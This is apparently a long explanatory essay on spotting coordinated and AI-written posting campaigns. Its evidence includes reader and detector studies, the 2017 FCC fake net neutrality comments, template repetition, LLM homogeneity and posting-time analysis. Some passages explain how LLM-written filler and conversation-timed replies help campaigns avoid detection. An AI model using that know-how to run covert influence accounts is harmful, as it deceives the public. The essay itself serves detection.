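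*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined posts with profile details and activity patterns, and identified accounts with 98.5% accuracy in the same network and 97.5% in a simulated one. Removing the posts barely changed accuracy (98.0% and 98.5%), but removing the profile details reduced it to 92.8% and 78.3%. Some of this may be an artefact, because the human accounts for the first comparison came from older research collections, and a program could do well by learning what accounts in those collections look like. Still, both projects suggest that software gets better results from account data, which few people check while scrolling through comments.

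Older detection tools are still used, but their results are inconsistent. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one widely used detector could reliably identify Reddit comments written by only one of the LLMs tested, GPT-4o.

### Readers who use LLMs every day

Practice makes people much better at recognizing longer AI-written texts. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were AI-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and an LLM had written the other half to the same headlines.

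Four of the nine readers rarely or never used LLMs for writing. On average, they labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also 51.7% of the human ones, so an AI article was only about 1.1 times as likely as a human one to get that label (the likelihood ratio). The five readers who often used LLMs for writing labelled 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones as AI, a ratio of about 23. These five judged 300 articles in all, and their majority verdict was wrong on one article. The inexperienced readers rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5, nearly as high as the experienced readers' 4.39.

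The experienced readers recognised words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people make more mistakes. This suggests that clumsy writing, once a sign of fake posting, is now weak evidence of a human writer.

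Russell and colleagues say they can't make claims about social media posts, and there are good reasons to expect worse results there, the simplest being that posts are short. If each sentence of an AI text provided independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, forty sentences would give a combined ratio of 1.2⁴⁰, or nearly 1,500, while two would give 1.44. Real sentences are not independent, so the first number is much too high, but the second is small either way. Graham W's comment about his mother is only 14 words long, so readers can't check it for a formulaic structure or a vague conclusion.

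Software also does worse on short texts. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best detector for longer messages had an AUC of 0.99 above 150 characters and 0.92 below 50. For whole documents, detection is now nearly solved, at least when a model wrote all of the text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current LLMs who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Anyone can paste a comment into a chatbot and ask the same question, but the documents in this test averaged 751 words, so the result may not hold for a 14-word comment.

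Even an experienced reader can fail to spot AI text when the model changes. One of the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. When the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, the same reader caught 16.7%, and then none after the researchers had the model write in a more human style. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four coped with the change. Five people are too few to show how common this failure is, and the researchers had recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer.

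Frequent users might well have noticed the standard model's emojis more consistently than the average participant did, but there would have been far fewer clues in the adapted model's tweets. We therefore can't assume that frequent users would have done much better on those tweets.

### Reader studies with newer models

Studies published in 2026 mostly find that ordinary readers identify AI-written text at or slightly above chance. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge whether texts in ten genres were written by AI, and about 59% of the judgements were correct. Readers tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but the reasons they gave had very little to do with whether they were right. Incoherence no longer seems to be a useful clue. Two detection tools scored 88% on the same texts.

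*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference in how they rated human and machine writing. Small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o. Differences between studies are hard to interpret because experiments in this field vary in almost every respect, including genre, language, participants and model, as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) points out.

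*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary feed, run in November with LinkedIn-style posts. The researchers had two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3, revise six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three revised posts, and later judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% of the time, and otherwise undecided.

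That figure slightly understates participants' ability to tell the posts apart, because three quarters of the posts were AI-revised and participants tended to assume that a human had written whatever they read. They labelled 43.0% of the revised posts as AI and 22.4% of the originals, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. They had noticed some difference, although with only six originals it may have been peculiar to those posts. It wouldn't help readers much in practice. If one post in ten were AI-revised, a reader's verdict of "AI" would raise the probability that a post was revised from 10% to about 18%.

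Readers recognised Claude's revisions 48.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Gemma's. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude, the larger model, writes more polished text, which makes it easier to recognise. A better model is therefore not necessarily harder to spot. But people also want polish when they ask for help with their writing, so the posts that look most like AI may well come from sincere users.

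### When suspicion falls on the wrong person

Every revised post in the LinkedIn experiment began as a real person's post, so a participant who correctly called one AI-written would have been wrong to conclude that the account was fake. Joos and colleagues distinguish four degrees of AI involvement. People may use AI only to plan a post, to improve the wording of their own draft, to add ideas to it, or to write the whole post from a brief instruction. Lena Ortiz's comment on Mill Road could fit any of the last three, depending on how much she told the chatbot.

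The third degree, in which AI adds ideas, is the most awkward. When Joos and colleagues had the models add one new idea to each post, readers rated the results as more trustworthy than posts with only light revision, although nobody had checked the additions. Readers could not see which ideas were the author's. Software is also less accurate when authorship is mixed. The best model that Desai and colleagues tested recognised AI prose 81% of the time when the ideas were human and 96% of the time when the ideas also came from AI, though some of the mixed texts had undergone only very light editing.

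Even perfect detection of AI text would reveal less about campaigns as more independent users write with AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts in a discussion belong to a campaign, that an LLM writes everything they post, and that a reader can always tell whether text is AI-written. If 5% of the other 900 people use AI to polish their comments, the reader will flag 145 accounts, 69% of them from the campaign. If 20% do, the reader will flag 280 accounts, only 36% of them from the campaign. In this example the likelihood ratio is one divided by the share of independent users who write with AI, so it drops from 20 to 5. The same reader would miss all three of the hired man's comments on Mill Road, because he typed them himself.

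AI writing is more common on some platforms than others. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, flagged 41% of long LinkedIn posts as AI-written but classified 98% of Reddit replies as human. Detectors can miss AI text, so the Reddit figure may be too high. If it is roughly right, most accusations of AI writing in Reddit threads are likely to be false, unless the accusers are much better than average at recognising it.

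*How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, describes a Reddit user named Campbell who was accused of writing with AI after she posted a comment meant to help a stranger. Her profile showed that she had defended herself against the charge about a dozen times in five months. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) examined such accusations among 25 million comments from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. They compared comments that drew accusations with similar ones that did not, and found that the features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human-written comments were accused. They conclude that these accusations increasingly work as social gatekeeping.

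Agreement among readers is weak evidence that a comment is AI-written. Research on short online profiles, described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that participants were poor at recognising AI text but tended to agree on what sounded like it. Five people who all find a comment suspicious may share the same mistaken idea of how a machine writes.

People writing in a second language are particularly at risk of being mistaken for fake posters. Dawkins and colleagues point out that generative AI can help people who aren't fluent to write clearly, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often, including people with different language skills. One likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use common words and standard constructions. Human readers can misjudge both polished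 and awkward English. Lena Ortiz's polished comment sounds artificial, but if she had posted her own unaided English, a neighbour might have taken her for a foreign troll using a bad translator.

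## Repeated text

Finding the same sentence under two names is better evidence of coordinated posting than a sense that a comment sounds artificial. Two people who share an opinion rarely put it in the same words. If they had a one in five chance of choosing the same next word at each point in a sentence, they would both write "Close it" one time in 25, but they would produce the same ten-word sentence only about once in ten million. The real odds depend on how conventional the wording is, since many people independently complain about "a waste of taxpayers' money". But when a match runs to a couple of sentences, the two texts almost certainly have a common source.

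That source may be innocent. A parents' group could give its members a paragraph about Mill Road to send to the council. Several commenters might quote the same line from the council's announcement, or repeat a local joke about the traffic. Fans of a singer may all post one slogan to get it noticed. Searching for the copied text will often show where it came from. In Murero's terms, copied text is evidence that contributions are connected, but not that anyone has concealed the connection.

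### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received about 22 million public comments on the proposal.

*Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a Pew Research Center study, found that only 6% of the comments were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of the total. The researchers treated two comments as the same if they scored at least 0.95 on a 0-to-1 scale of textual similarity. Comments with the same sentences in a different order still matched, scoring 0.98. But a comment containing only the first sentence of a form letter did not match one containing the first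 two, so some of the "unique" 6% were probably copies too.

In HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), data scientist Jeff Kao described a less obvious kind of copying. After setting aside exact duplicates, he had almost 3 million different texts. He used software to group them by meaning, and fewer than 800,000 belonged to no group. The largest group in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million comments, nearly all worded differently. A program had apparently built them by swapping synonyms into the same sentence frames. A frame with eight gaps and three choices for each yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of one sentence.

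Hitlin and colleagues quote one comment saying that "Obama's policy to take over the web is a betrayal of net neutrality" and another saying that the previous administration's "policy to control the Internet is a betrayal of the open Internet". Anyone who reads the two together will see the pattern. Kao says the same of five of the 1.3 million comments laid side by side, but adds that they are hard to catch when scattered among 22 million.

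Text analysis could not establish who had sent the comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated that question and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to an Associated Press story (Arbel, 2021). Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million opposing repeal. The office could not identify who was behind another 1.6 million comments in favour of net neutrality.

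The industry campaign cost about 49 cents per comment, slightly more than Musser's estimate for an original post by a paid writer, even though its text was mostly boilerplate. The money was supposed to pay for real people's names and consent, but the firms the organisers hired, which collect personal details for marketing, made up the consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one advertising company that claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach, and most of the rest from records for an earlier FCC consultation. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. An LLM could have worded each comment differently, but the campaign would still have needed people's names.

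### Copies that were not fake

Many of the copied comments came from real people. Hitlin and colleagues traced the most common text to a form on battleforthenet.com, a site that campaigned for net neutrality. They also reported that 475,482 comments, nearly all variations on that site's text, had arrived in a single second on 19 July. Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind the site, objected in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that it had sent those comments as one file, using a bulk-upload option that the FCC encouraged. The group had an interest in defending its petition, but its explanation fits the timing. Hitlin and colleagues also say there is nothing inherently wrong with filing comments in bulk.

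The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) notes that a fill-in-the-blank letter, which produces varied wording, isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. Some repeated text came from jokes. At least 34 comments referred to the animated film *Bee Movie*, some with parts of its script, and 2,167 people or programs gave their name as "MyNameJeff".

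These figures allow a rough estimate of how well copying separated fake comments from genuine ones. If 94% of 22 million comments were copies, there were about 20.7 million copies. Only 18 million comments were fake, so at least 2.7 million of the 4 million genuine comments, or about two thirds, were copies. Even if every fake comment was a copy, the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.5. "Genuine" here only means that the Attorney General's office did not count the comment as fake, so the real ratio could be somewhat different. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, observes that government agencies often receive comments through organised mass campaigns, so copying is normal in that setting. The ratio would be much higher for comments under a newspaper story, where few people paste in text from a petition.

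Copies were so common that the apparent balance of opinion depended on how analysts treated them. The table uses counts from *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, a study by the data-analysis consultancy Emprata.

| Comments counted | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 60% | 39% |
| All except those from a disposable-email service | 38% | 61% |
| Each distinct text once | 99% | 1% |

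Broadband for America funded the study, according to TechSpot. Kao had once clerked for an FCC commissioner and admired her support for net neutrality. Despite these opposite leanings, their results for original comments agree. In a random sample of 1,000 comments that belonged to no group, Kao found only three that clearly favoured repeal. People who write their own comments may not represent the public.

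The counts for individual texts are less consistent. Emprata found one sentence in favour of net neutrality 7,569,190 times. These were probably the 19-year-old's comments, since the totals are close, but the sentence is missing from Hitlin and colleagues' list of the most common texts. They counted 2.8 million copies of their top entry, while Emprata counted 445,658 copies of what looks like the same text. The analysts evidently grouped comments differently, so the only secure finding is the broad one that copies greatly outnumbered original comments.

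### The chance of seeing a repeat

An analyst can compare every comment with every other, but a reader sees only a few. Let *T* be the number of templates that a campaign uses, and suppose that each of its posts is equally likely to come from any of them. The first post a reader sees can't repeat anything. The second avoids the first one's template with probability 1 − 1/*T*, the third avoids both earlier templates with probability 1 − 2/*T*, and so on. The chance that a reader of *k* campaign posts sees at least one repeat is therefore

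P(repeat) = 1 − (1 − 1/*T*) × (1 − 2/*T*) × … × (1 − (*k* − 1)/*T*).

| Campaign posts seen | 20 templates | 200 templates | 2,000 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 56% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 98.5% | 29% | 3.3% |

When repeats are rare, someone who reads *k* of a campaign's posts, written from *T* templates, has a chance of roughly *k*(*k* − 1)/2*T* of seeing the same template twice. Ten times as many templates make a repeat about a tenth as likely, while reading twice as many of the campaign's posts makes it about four times as likely. But readers see other people's posts too, so if one post in ten belongs to the campaign, someone has to read about 60 posts to see six of the campaign's.

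The calculation understates the chance of noticing a repeat because campaigns seldom use their templates evenly, and favouring some templates makes repeats more likely. But it also overstates that chance by assuming that readers always remember the first post when the second appears, perhaps days later and under another name. If readers recognised each matching pair only half the time, the chance of noticing a repeat among six posts from 20 templates would drop from 56% to about 32%.

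An LLM can use a different template for every post, so no reader will find an exact copy, however good their memory. The hired commenter on Mill Road does the same by hand, since he needs only three comments.

### An early experiment with machine-written comments

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss reports an early test in which a machine wrote each comment separately. In October 2019 the US government was consulting the public on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an LLM OpenAI had released that year, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in other states. The model wrote 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

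The government's website accepted all 1,001 artificial comments over about four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss then identified them to the agency and withdrew them so they would not affect the decision.

For the reader test, Weiss recruited 198 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first had to sort six comments, including three machine-written ones chosen because they were obviously irrelevant or incoherent. The 108 people who got at least five right then judged 20 more, drawn from a pool of 50 machine-written comments and 50 that other people had presumably written. They were right 49.63% of the time, and nobody got more than 15 of the 20 right. They labelled 31% of the machine-written comments and 33% of the others "bot", so the label was no evidence that a comment was machine-written.

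Some of the readers' mistakes involved traces of copying. One real commenter had left in the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a form letter, and only 29% of the people who judged the comment thought a human had written it. Those who attributed it to a machine were wrong, though they may have been right to suspect that it came from an organised campaign.

Weiss rejected about half of the GPT-2 comments he reviewed, so the ones he kept were more convincing than the model's usual output. The experiment therefore shows what a person and a weak model could do together in 2019. Current models are far better, and their output would need much less filtering.

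The test also asked people to judge each comment individually, rather than whether several seemed to come from one source. They might have done better at the second task. Two of the machine-written comments that Weiss reproduces open with the same 20-word sentence, which says the Idaho plan "has problems as it is currently written". The model may have picked this up from a form letter, although Weiss had tried to remove such phrases from the training data.

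### Same words and same meaning

Finding reworded copies requires a measure of how alike two texts are. The simplest one counts shared words. If *A* is the set of different words in one text and *B* the set in the other, their Jaccard similarity is

J(*A*, *B*) = number of words in both ÷ number of words in either.

The word-overlap score runs from 0, when two comments share no words, to 1, when they use the same set of words. The table compares three invented comments with "Small shops will close if customers can't park nearby."

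| Second comment | Words in both ÷ words in either | Jaccard similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops will shut if customers can't park nearby. | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 | The same |
| Local businesses will shut without parking for their customers. | 2 ÷ 16 | 0.13 | Nearly the same |
| Small shops will not close if customers can't park nearby. | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.90 | The opposite |

Word overlap detects the lightly edited copy but not the paraphrase, and it is highest for the comment that disagrees. The two comments about Obama's internet policy have a word overlap of 0.39.

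To compare meanings, software uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text. The model learns to give similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. If the two lists are **u** and **v**, their cosine similarity is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| |**v**|),

where the top line multiplies the lists together number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their sizes. Two texts about the same thing usually score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The paraphrase about local businesses would score high. Hitlin and colleagues used the same formula, but they applied it to the characters in each comment, so their scores measured wording. Kao's software compared meanings, so it could group the 1.3 million reworded comments.

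### How alike one model's texts are

Posts that share no sentences may still share arguments, a structure or turns of phrase if one LLM wrote them all. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

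Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, most of which respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In the original study's data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all same-request pairs, scores above 0.8 were two to three times as common. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implied.

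Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Two answers picked at random would both use a river about 65% of the time. When the researchers reworded the request, the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

People like rivers too, so nobody can tell how much of this sameness is peculiar to machines without asking people the same question, which has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three requests on a crowdsourcing service, but dropped the results because they suspected that LLMs had written most of the "human" answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes better evidence from a study by Wenger and Kenett, in which LLMs' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another substantially more than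 people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in structure.

A comment thread differs from a creativity test. Mill Road's real residents would mention parking repeatedly because the proposal affects it. Readers could treat similarity as a sign of a campaign only if its posts were more alike than ordinary comments on the same story.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes wording and meaning separately in the answers of 18 models. The table shows some of the results, converted to similarity scores where 1 means identical. BLEU, the wording score, measures how many short runs of words two texts share.

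| Pair of answers | Meaning (embedding) | Wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same request | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Different models, same request | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Random pairs from all requests | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Even two answers from the same model share little wording, so a reader looking for copied phrases would seldom find any. Models were more consistent in how they opened and closed an answer, and these habits differed between models. Of the measures that changed between 2024 and 2026, most showed answers from the same model becoming more alike, and most showed answers from different models becoming less alike. A campaign that relies on one recent model may therefore produce more uniform text than it would have in 2024.

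Still, these were answers to chatbot requests, often long enough to have headings and lists, which short comments lack. Extra training can also remove some habits. Dawkins and colleagues found that standard models repeated words more than real Twitter users did, and used more adverbs and verbs for thoughts and feelings. Training GPT-4o on real tweets made the differences in adverbs and these verbs negligible.

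### Whether readers notice

Software detects this sameness easily, but there is much less evidence about how well people do. Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three annotators per pair. Their ratings of meaning agreed only moderately with the embedding scores (rank correlation 0.42). Matching the answers sentence by sentence predicted the ratings better (0.61). In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85, the annotators rated the similarity of meaning 3 out of 5 and the similarity of form 1.

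People can therefore see similarities between LLM texts, but they don't see everything that an embedding measures, and layout also influences their judgments. These annotators were shown both texts together and told to compare them. Qiu and colleagues did not test people scrolling through a feed, who have no such pairing or instructions. Neither did Weiss or Dawkins and colleagues, whose participants judged whether each text was machine-written. Some people mentioned repetition on Botometer's feedback form, but that evidence is mostly from before ChatGPT.

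A reader who does notice that two comments sound alike has a new innocent explanation to consider. If one of Lena Ortiz's neighbours asked a chatbot to help write a comment welcoming the closure, it might well produce another one in the voice of a long-standing resident who looks forward to cleaner air and safer streets. This could happen even if the neighbours had never spoken to each other and had used different chatbots. Before LLMs, two comments that matched so closely would have been good evidence that somebody had handed out a text.

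## Bursts and synchronised timing

The hired commenter on Mill Road left 51 and 39 minutes between his three comments. If he had posted all three within a minute, a reader might have been suspicious whatever they said. Timing can look suspicious in several ways. A single account may post too much, at intervals too regular for a person, or in bursts. Different accounts may also show synchrony, which means they post at nearly the same moments more often than chance predicts. Only synchrony bears directly on coordination, because the other signals each describe a single account.

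### Ordinary people post in bursts

*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) examined the email of several thousand people and found that a typical user sends several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. Instant messages, print jobs and online games follow the same pattern. Barabási argues that this happens because people choose what to do next by priority. They do urgent things almost at once and leave unimportant ones until nothing more pressing is left, which may take days. In simulations, a list of only two tasks was enough to produce bursts, but the very long waits disappeared if the simulated person picked tasks at random. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) found bursts in phone calls and library loans too.

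A simple measure of burstiness uses the gaps between an account's successive posts. If *m* is the mean gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, then

B = (*s* − *m*) ÷ (*s* + *m*).

If an account posts exactly once an hour, the gaps between its posts are all equal, so *s* is 0 and B is −1. If it posts at random moments, *s* roughly equals *m* and B is about 0. If it has many short gaps and a few very long ones, *s* is much larger than *m* and B approaches 1.

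Suppose a Mill Road resident posts at 8:00, 8:02, 8:05 and 8:06, goes to work, and posts again at 18:00 and 18:04. The gaps are 2, 3, 1, 594 and 4 minutes, so *m* is 121, *s* is 237 and B is 0.32. Five gaps can't produce a value above 0.33, so B is low even though the posts form two obvious bursts. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, give a corrected formula for short histories. Without the correction, even an account with ten posts can't score much above 0.5, so the plain measure works best for accounts with many posts.

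Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020), in *Russian trolls speaking Russian*, calculated B for Internet Research Agency (the Russian troll factory) accounts that had tweeted at least 30 times in a year. *Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (2019) did the same for busy users and busy threads on a discussion site. The table shows both sets of figures.

| Whose timing | B |
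|---|---|
| Perfectly regular posting | −1 |
| Internet Research Agency accounts in 2014 (median) | −0.73 |
| Internet Research Agency accounts in 2016 (median) | −0.36 |
| Random posting | 0 |
| Ordinary Twitter users | About 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Frequent commenters on the discussion site (mean) | 0.45 |
| All the comments arriving on one busy post (mean) | 0.85 |

The fake accounts were less bursty than ordinary people. At least 95% of them had a B below 0, and their gaps clustered around round numbers, such as multiples of 20 minutes in 2015 and of 30 minutes in the next two years. Vesselkov and colleagues infer that the agency used scheduling tools, though seldom for more than half of any account's tweets. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) describes something similar among accounts that sold reposts. They typically waited about an hour between reposts, while people tended to repost in quicker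 succession. (The average of the accounts' median gaps was longer for people, at 253 minutes against 69, presumably because some people hardly ever repost.)

So a burst of posts from one account proves little, and if anything it suggests that a person runs the account. Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but many honest accounts also post on a schedule, such as the Mill Road bakery, which lists its bread every day. *My Views Do Not Reflect Those of My Employer* (2024) found that organisations' official accounts had a regular peak on weekday mornings, which may come from scheduled posts.

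The Russian accounts also show how much less of a burst a reader sees by following one account than by counting them all. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. For a little over a day, starting at about nine the next morning, the agency's accounts sent an average of 2,484 tweets an hour about the crash or under its hashtags, 9.4 times their overall rate for the month. Around 288 accounts were active in an average hour, compared with 98 normally. By those figures, each active account was posting only about three times as fast as usual, and the rest of the surge came from more accounts being active.

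### How often accounts coincide by chance

Two unconnected accounts will sometimes post in the same minute. Suppose they post *n*₁ and *n*₂ times at random moments during a period *T*. A given post by one account falls within a time *d* of a given post by the other with a probability of about 2*d*/*T*, because it can come up to *d* before or up to *d* after. There are *n*₁ × *n*₂ pairs of posts, so the expected number of coincidences is about

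*n*₁ × *n*₂ × 2*d*/*T*.

If both accounts post ten times a day and *d* is one minute, we would expect 10 × 10 × 2 ÷ 1,440, or 0.14, chance coincidences a day, which is about one a week. A single coincidence is therefore almost no evidence of coordination. Three or more in one day would happen by chance only about one day in 2,500, so repeated coincidences between two particular accounts soon become hard to explain by chance.

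Nobody knows in advance which two accounts to watch, and a thousand such accounts form 499,500 pairs. On an average day, they would produce some 69,000 coincidences, and around 200 pairs would coincide at least three times. An analyst who looked for synchronised pairs would therefore find many, even if every account were independent.

Real people coincide more often than this, because they don't post at random. If both accounts post only during the same 16 waking hours, the expected number rises from 0.14 to 0.21. News has a much larger effect. *Timescales of Massive Human Entrainment* (2014) examined tweets about memorable remarks in US presidential debates, including one about Big Bird from *Sesame Street*. The first tweets appeared 4 to 11 seconds after each remark, and tweeting peaked within 23 to 67 seconds. Thousands of strangers wrote about the same thing within minutes of one another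 because they were watching the same programme.

If two independent accounts each make five of their ten daily posts during the same hour of breaking news, the expected number of coincidences in that hour is 5 × 5 × 2 ÷ 60, or 0.83, six times the original figure for a whole day. News also makes it harder to tell bots from people. *Broker Bots* (2014) found that bots and other accounts had similar timing during major events, so data from the event alone hardly separated them.

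Analysts reduce chance matches by counting only accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time, as in Schoch and colleagues' one-minute rule. Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021), in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, looked for accounts that used the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes. Some of the users this method strongly linked were arguing opposite sides under the same hashtag. Requiring two shared items, such as a hashtag and a link in the same tweet, made such errors less likely.

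AI can give every post in a campaign its own wording, so a search for identical messages finds no matches even when the posts are synchronised. Shared links, hashtags and reposts may still reveal the campaign, but without them the analyst has only the posting times, and many unrelated accounts post at the same time by chance.

A campaign may also never have been synchronised. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, looked for shared reposts in 14 known campaigns. When the reposts had to come within seconds or a minute of each other, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared constantly in some campaigns and almost never in others. Allowing more time between reposts revealed slower campaigns but also included more ordinary users.

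### What a reader can see of the clock

Magelinski and colleagues say that synchronised behaviour is extremely difficult to find by eye, and the design of most social media makes it even harder.

Many sites and apps round the posting times they display. If a site rounds down to whole hours, two comments labelled "3h" could have been posted up to an hour apart. If they were posted independently at random moments in that hour, the chance that they were posted within a minute of each other is 1 − (59/60)², or about 3%. A reader therefore learns very little from the matching labels. Some sites show the exact time to anyone who opens the post or hovers over the label, but few people scrolling through a thread have a reason to do that for every comment.

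Feeds that rank posts by predicted interest or popularity hide timing in a different way. Of forty posts published within ten minutes, a reader may see two on Tuesday and one on Thursday, with unrelated posts in between. Ranking can also put posts from different days next to each other, making them look like a burst. Elmas mentions that researchers have had to audit Reddit's popular-posts feed and TikTok's comment ranking from outside to learn how these platforms choose what people see.

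A reader can check the timing of a single account's posts on its profile if the history is public. Some platforms let users hide past posts or show them only to approved followers, and people with nothing to hide use these settings for privacy. Where the history is visible, the reader still has to scroll back through it and note the times, which is tedious and covers only one account. The newspaper's thread about Mill Road shows exact times in order, which is about as good a view as a reader gets. But each of the hired man's personas commented only once, so none of them has a gap between comments to measure.

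### Better text and better scheduling

Operators could always spread their posts out, because a program doesn't need to be able to write to wait an hour between posts. The Internet Research Agency was using a similar program in 2014. Producing enough material to fill the schedule used to be expensive. The agency got around this partly by reusing existing content. About three quarters of its Russian-language tweets were reposts or contained a link, and its most common hashtags included ones for news, sport and cars.

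LLMs make original filler posts cheap. Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts that each publish ten ordinary posts a day about topics such as football, the weather or pets. That comes to 30,000 posts in a 30-day month. They would cost $13,200 at Musser's average of 44 cents for a human-written post, or about $300 at roughly a cent for a machine-written one.

Filler makes a burst harder to notice. Twenty posts about Mill Road on the day of the council's vote stand out if an account has posted little else, but they are much less noticeable among 300 others from the same month, especially since many real residents would also post more that day.

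Because AI can write relevant text at little cost, accounts can also reply as conversations develop. An operator with a stock of prepared messages tends to post them when they are ready, whether or not anyone is discussing the subject. A program that can read and answer a thread can wait until people start talking. Its posts then follow the conversation's own sharp bursts, so they blend in with everyone else's. Such a campaign has less need to flood a discussion all at once, and software can keep adapting an account's behaviour after it joins in.

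It is unclear how many campaigns do this. According to Wang and colleagues, LLM-driven bots still often post, repost or reply many times within short intervals, so operators who use LLMs to improve their text don't necessarily improve the timing of their posts.

Accounts can post varied text and still be closely synchronised. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied Moltbook, a site opened in January 2026 for AI agents (programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks). Four accounts had written 32% of the site's comments, nearly all on one day. The average similarity between comments within each account was 0.157, compared with 0.258 elsewhere on the site, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. But when two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

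Li concludes that one operator ran all four, but concedes that such varied text could point to several operators. Unrelated programs that respond quickly to new posts would also tend to respond at about the same time, so common ownership is a reasonable inference but not established.

### Timing evidence that better text leaves in place

Volume is the most obvious example. The busiest of the four Moltbook accounts wrote 46,074 comments. If nearly all of them fell on the one day, the account commented about every two seconds for 24 hours, which no person could do, however human the writing seemed. Lower volumes are harder to judge because some people post hundreds of times a day, and an operator can divide the same output among more accounts. Extreme volume is therefore good evidence of automation, but a modest posting rate doesn't show that an account is genuine.

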